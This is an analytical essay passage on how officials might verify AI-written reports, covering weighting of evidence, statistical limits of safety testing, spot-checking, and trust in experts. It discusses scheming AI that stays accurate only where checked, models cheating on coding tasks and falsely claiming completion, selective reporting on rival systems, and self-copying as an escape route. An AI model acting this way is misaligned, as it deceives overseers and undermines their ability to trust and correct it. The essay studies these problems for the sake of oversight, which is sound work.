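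Carlsmith's examples of conceptual research include philosophy, futurism and some political debates. He thinks humanity has a fairly weak record of evaluating such work, because disagreements last so long. Highly abstract work can fall outside this group. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual advance, but it made predictions that astronomers could test.

AI safety research includes all three sorts. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes AI agents working on ten known faults in AI models, which benchmarks or automated audits could measure. It warns that the results may not apply to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Carlsmith thinks people should automate the testable work first and use it to find better ways of evaluating the rest.

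Mistakes in conceptual work could matter a great deal. Forethought gives the example of people handing the future to digital minds that are not conscious, or mistreating conscious ones. It is hard to say what observation would reveal either mistake.

People can still check individual steps in an argument. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, start from the idea that arguments are easier to judge than the conclusions they support. They collected 951 critiques of positions in philosophy, politics and AI safety, and rated how well each critique worked. One position claims to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone:

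1. Aunt Dahlia thinks that Bertie has a moral duty to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia thinks is true.
3. So Bertie really does have this duty.

One critique objects that the first premise already contains a moral claim. Three raters gave it overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. Claude Opus 4 gave the same critique 0.9. A better critique finds the moral claim in the second premise, and the three raters scored it between 0.95 and 1. A careful reader can see that this critique is better without deciding whether facts can ever imply a moral duty.

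Newer models generally agreed with the raters more often, but letting a model reason at length before answering made little difference. Cooper and colleagues suspect that developers train this kind of reasoning mostly on mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to verify. That fits Wei's "verifier's law". However, the raters' judgments are themselves opinions, and one person supplied 946 of the 1,458 ratings.

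Counterexamples are also less conclusive outside mathematics. A calculator can confirm the counterexample to Euler's conjecture, but someone has to judge whether a counterexample to a definition works. In *The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026), AI models proposed counterexamples to definitions of 20 everyday concepts and revised the definitions in response. Against the definition of a game as "an activity done for fun", a model described a stressed professional poker player who wasn't having fun, and all five human raters accepted the objection. On a sample of 60 counterexamples, however, the raters accepted an average of 32 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.5 accepted 60 per cent. The raters, all academics or graduate students, did not agree closely with one another either, with kappa scores between pairs of raters ranging from 0.10 to 0.38.

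Repeating the process for 50 rounds with a mixture of models lengthened the average definition from 11 words to 95, but its accuracy, as rated by Opus 4.5, stopped improving after the second round. If the public body asked AI systems to refine its definition of "concealment", it might get a longer definition that was no better.

### Weighing facts that are all true

Even with an agreed definition, officials have to decide how much each fact counts. In the invented example below, two officials accept the same three facts and start at even odds that the developer concealed errors. For each fact, each official multiplies the odds by a number.

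| Fact | First official | Second official |
|---|---|---|
| A memo proposes leaving an error out of the release notes | × 5 | × 2 |
| The developer published a correction two weeks later | × ½ | × ¼ |
| The model failed to admit 23 per cent of its mistakes | × 2 | × 1 |
| Odds of concealment | 5 to 1 | 1 to 2 |

The officials reach opposite verdicts on the memo, and no page in the archive can show which of them is right. An AI that wrote the report would also have to choose weights, and might not state them. Officials can ask for the weights and check whether changing them changes the verdict. If every reasonable set of weights gives the same verdict, the dispute over weights doesn't affect the conclusion. Officials can also replace part of the judgement with a narrower question that they might be able to answer from a single email, such as whether a manager knew about a particular error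 and told staff not to disclose it.

Facts can also share a hidden weakness. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute discuss plans to use AI agents to establish whether the next AI system is safe. They imagine ten research papers that each provide evidence that the new system isn't scheming, meaning secretly pursuing its own aim, and that all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. Each paper may be sound on its own terms, but if the theory is wrong, all ten fail.

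Suppose, for illustration, that a safe system would certainly produce a reassuring result in each paper and a scheming one would do so half the time. If the papers were independent, ten reassuring results would raise the odds that the system is safe from even to 1,024 to 1. Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the papers' shared theory is wrong and that, if it is, a scheming system would pass all ten tests. The odds would then be only about 10 to 1, and the chance that the system is scheming would be about 9 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. Another 90 reassuring papers based on the same theory would hardly change that.

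Officials could reduce the problem by relying on a few key papers. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that if an AI picks the papers, people have to trust its judgement about which ones matter. Safety engineers sometimes draw networks that show which pieces of evidence depend on one another. These make the known connections easier to examine, but they leave out the unknown ones.

### "This AI system is safe"

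A claim that an AI system is safe combines all these difficulties. It is a forecast of what the system will do after release. It depends on a contestable definition of "safe" and on a judgement about many pieces of evidence. It is also a universal claim about every situation the system might meet.

Suppose the developer says that its model never deceives users. One authentic log of the model deceiving a user would refute this. If the model passes 10,000 randomly chosen tests, officials can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than about 0.03 per cent of the time. At that rate, a model with a million conversations a day could still deceive about 300 users daily. To lower the limit to one failure in a million, officials would need about three million tests without a failure.

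These calculations assume that the tests resemble real use. The most serious failures may occur only when a system has a real chance to do damage, and as Bowkis and colleagues note, nobody can safely give it that chance as a test. Researchers therefore rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests, experiments on models with deliberately introduced faults, and measurements of a model's internal activity. Officials can check the results, but using them to predict how the system will behave after release requires judgement. If that judgement is too optimistic, people may release a dangerous system before they discover the mistake.

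Anchoring supports a warning that something is wrong better than a reassurance that nothing is. For example, the transcripts of OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face are enough to refute a claim that those agents would stay within their test, even if many other tests went well. As with an AI checker's findings, officials can examine the log behind a warning, but a report that nothing is wrong has no such log.

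An alarm may still prove less than it seems to. Few developers claim that their models never make mistakes, and one false statement to a user doesn't refute the claim that such statements are rare. It also doesn't show that the model meant to deceive anyone. The developer may have corrected the fault since, in which case officials have to repeat the test on the new version. A misaligned AI could also report real faults in a rival system while staying silent about similar faults in its own. Officials who counted these true alarms would wrongly conclude that the rival was worse.

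Some narrower reassurances are easier to support. Engineers can inspect whether a system has a network connection, and auditors can test whether a payment goes through without a person's approval. Carlsmith discusses closing off an AI's dangerous options, such as copying itself to outside computers, so that people depend less on its intentions. The claim that no way out exists is still universal, but engineers can check it by searching the computers and connections around the system rather than everything the system might decide to do.

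### An AI that is accurate wherever people look

Suppose officials have checked 200 of an AI's claims over several months and found no errors. The AI could still mislead them about its developer's honesty, which they can't check. A misaligned AI would have good reason to be accurate wherever people can check and to mislead them only where they can't. The table tracks three kinds of AI, with invented starting probabilities.

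| Kind of AI | Before checking (%) | After 200 correct claims (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest and careful | 60 | 91 |
| Honest but wrong in 2% of its claims | 35 | 1 |
| Accurate only where people check | 5 | 8 |

The record almost rules out a careless AI. It doesn't make the third kind of AI less likely, because that kind passes every check as reliably as the first. Its probability rises slightly, because the careless AI is now so unlikely. Checking thousands more claims would leave it at about 8 per cent. This figure depends heavily on the starting probability, which people disagree about. Carlsmith wrote in April 2025 that he thought the models of the time were quite unlikely to be scheming.

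The same pattern can arise without any intention to deceive. Bowkis and colleagues argue that when developers train AI systems on human approval, the errors that remain will tend to be the ones people don't notice. They cite developers' tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. People can catch many such errors today, but Bowkis and colleagues expect them to become harder to spot as tasks become harder to verify.

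Strictly speaking, anchoring does not require people to trust one claim because they have checked another. Officials who accept only what they have checked lose nothing if the AI is of the third kind. But they need a verdict, and they can't check all of it. Some respondents to the Google survey had also stopped checking once an AI seemed reliable.

A better reply is that people can keep the AI from knowing what they will check. If they draw a random sample after the report is finished, the AI has to be accurate about everything they might check. Officials can also ask questions that look impossible to check but whose answers they already have. Bowkis and colleagues suggest experiments of this kind, using research completed after a model's training data ended, or tasks that experts can judge but ordinary users can't. The public body could give the AI the records of an old investigation, with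 the names changed, and compare its verdict with what later came out in court.

Spot-checking works well against an AI that lies often, but less well against one that lies rarely. If officials check a random 15 per cent of the claims in each report, an AI that includes one false claim in each of ten reports has about a 20 per cent chance of never being caught. If it lies only once, in the most important report, that chance is 85 per cent. Checking every claim that the report's conclusions depend on would make a single lie much less likely to go unnoticed, provided that people can check those claims.

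The hidden questions are less reliable. A capable AI may recognise an old case, or at least suspect that it is being tested. It will also be able to tell that nobody can yet score a forecast for 2050, however officials word the question. No past case answers the questions people most want answered, such as whether a new kind of AI system is safe. Officials would have to assume that an AI that was honest about old investigations would also be honest about these questions.

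Carlsmith treats this as a problem of how an AI's behaviour generalises from work that people can judge to work that they can't. He hopes that many behavioural experiments, along with tools for examining a model's internal workings, will make this generalisation more predictable. But he acknowledges that a scheming AI could distort the behavioural evidence. If people had to use AI systems that might be scheming, he would be more optimistic about getting safe experimental research from them than safe conceptual research, and would want the arrangement to be temporary.

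If officials check a random 60 of an AI's 400 claims and find no errors, they can reasonably put more trust in the other 340, provided those are claims of the same kind. The checks give them much less reason to accept the AI's conclusion about what all 400 mean.

### Evidence that only experts can read

Some evidence can be checked, but not by most people. Few members of the public could read a Lean theorem about fluids or find the flaw in a statistical script. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in "Epistemic Dependence" (1985) that this is a normal part of knowledge. Someone can have good reason to believe a claim without having the evidence for it, if they have good reason to think that an expert has it. Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig gives the example of a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone. He concluded that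 it is sometimes more rational to defer to others than to think for oneself.

In a later essay, "The Role of Trust in Knowledge" (1991), Hardwig added that people who rely on experts trust their character as well as their competence. An expert has to be honest, work carefully and know the limits of their knowledge. So for most of the public, "checkable" means checkable by someone they trust. A newspaper reader who can't read the script, for example, has to rely on an official who can.

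In "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that laypeople can use to choose between experts who disagree: how well each expert argues against the other, how many other experts agree with each, what qualifications or endorsements each has, what interests might bias each, and how often each has been right before.

Laypeople can look up an expert's qualifications and some possible conflicts of interest. METR's report on OpenAI, for instance, disclosed that METR had accepted free computing from the company. Skill in argument is a weaker guide, because a fluent speaker can defend a bad position, and AI systems can be very fluent. Counting supporters can also mislead. Goldman argued that further experts add weight only if they reached their view somewhat independently, and that followers who would repeat any opinion their leader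 held add none. Panels of AI checkers that share the same errors have the same weakness.

Goldman thought that an expert's past success might be the best evidence. A layperson can't follow an astronomer's calculations but can see whether the eclipse happens on time. This check works for experts whose predictions come true or fail within a few years. It doesn't help much with the long-run danger from AI, where the specialists and superforecasters were equally accurate on early questions and still disagreed after months of argument. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that specialists may have a career incentive to see high risks in their own field, but that incentive wouldn't show that their warnings are false.

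Relying on experts is still different from relying on the AI that wrote the report. Experts can work for rival institutions, lose their reputations, and show each other the mistakes they find. This benefits the public even if they can't follow the details, as long as the experts examine the evidence independently. If all the experts ask the same AI model to read it for them, their agreement may amount to a single opinion. Bowkis and colleagues also think that future AI systems may produce safety arguments that no human can follow. An expert could then only report what another AI had said about such an argument.
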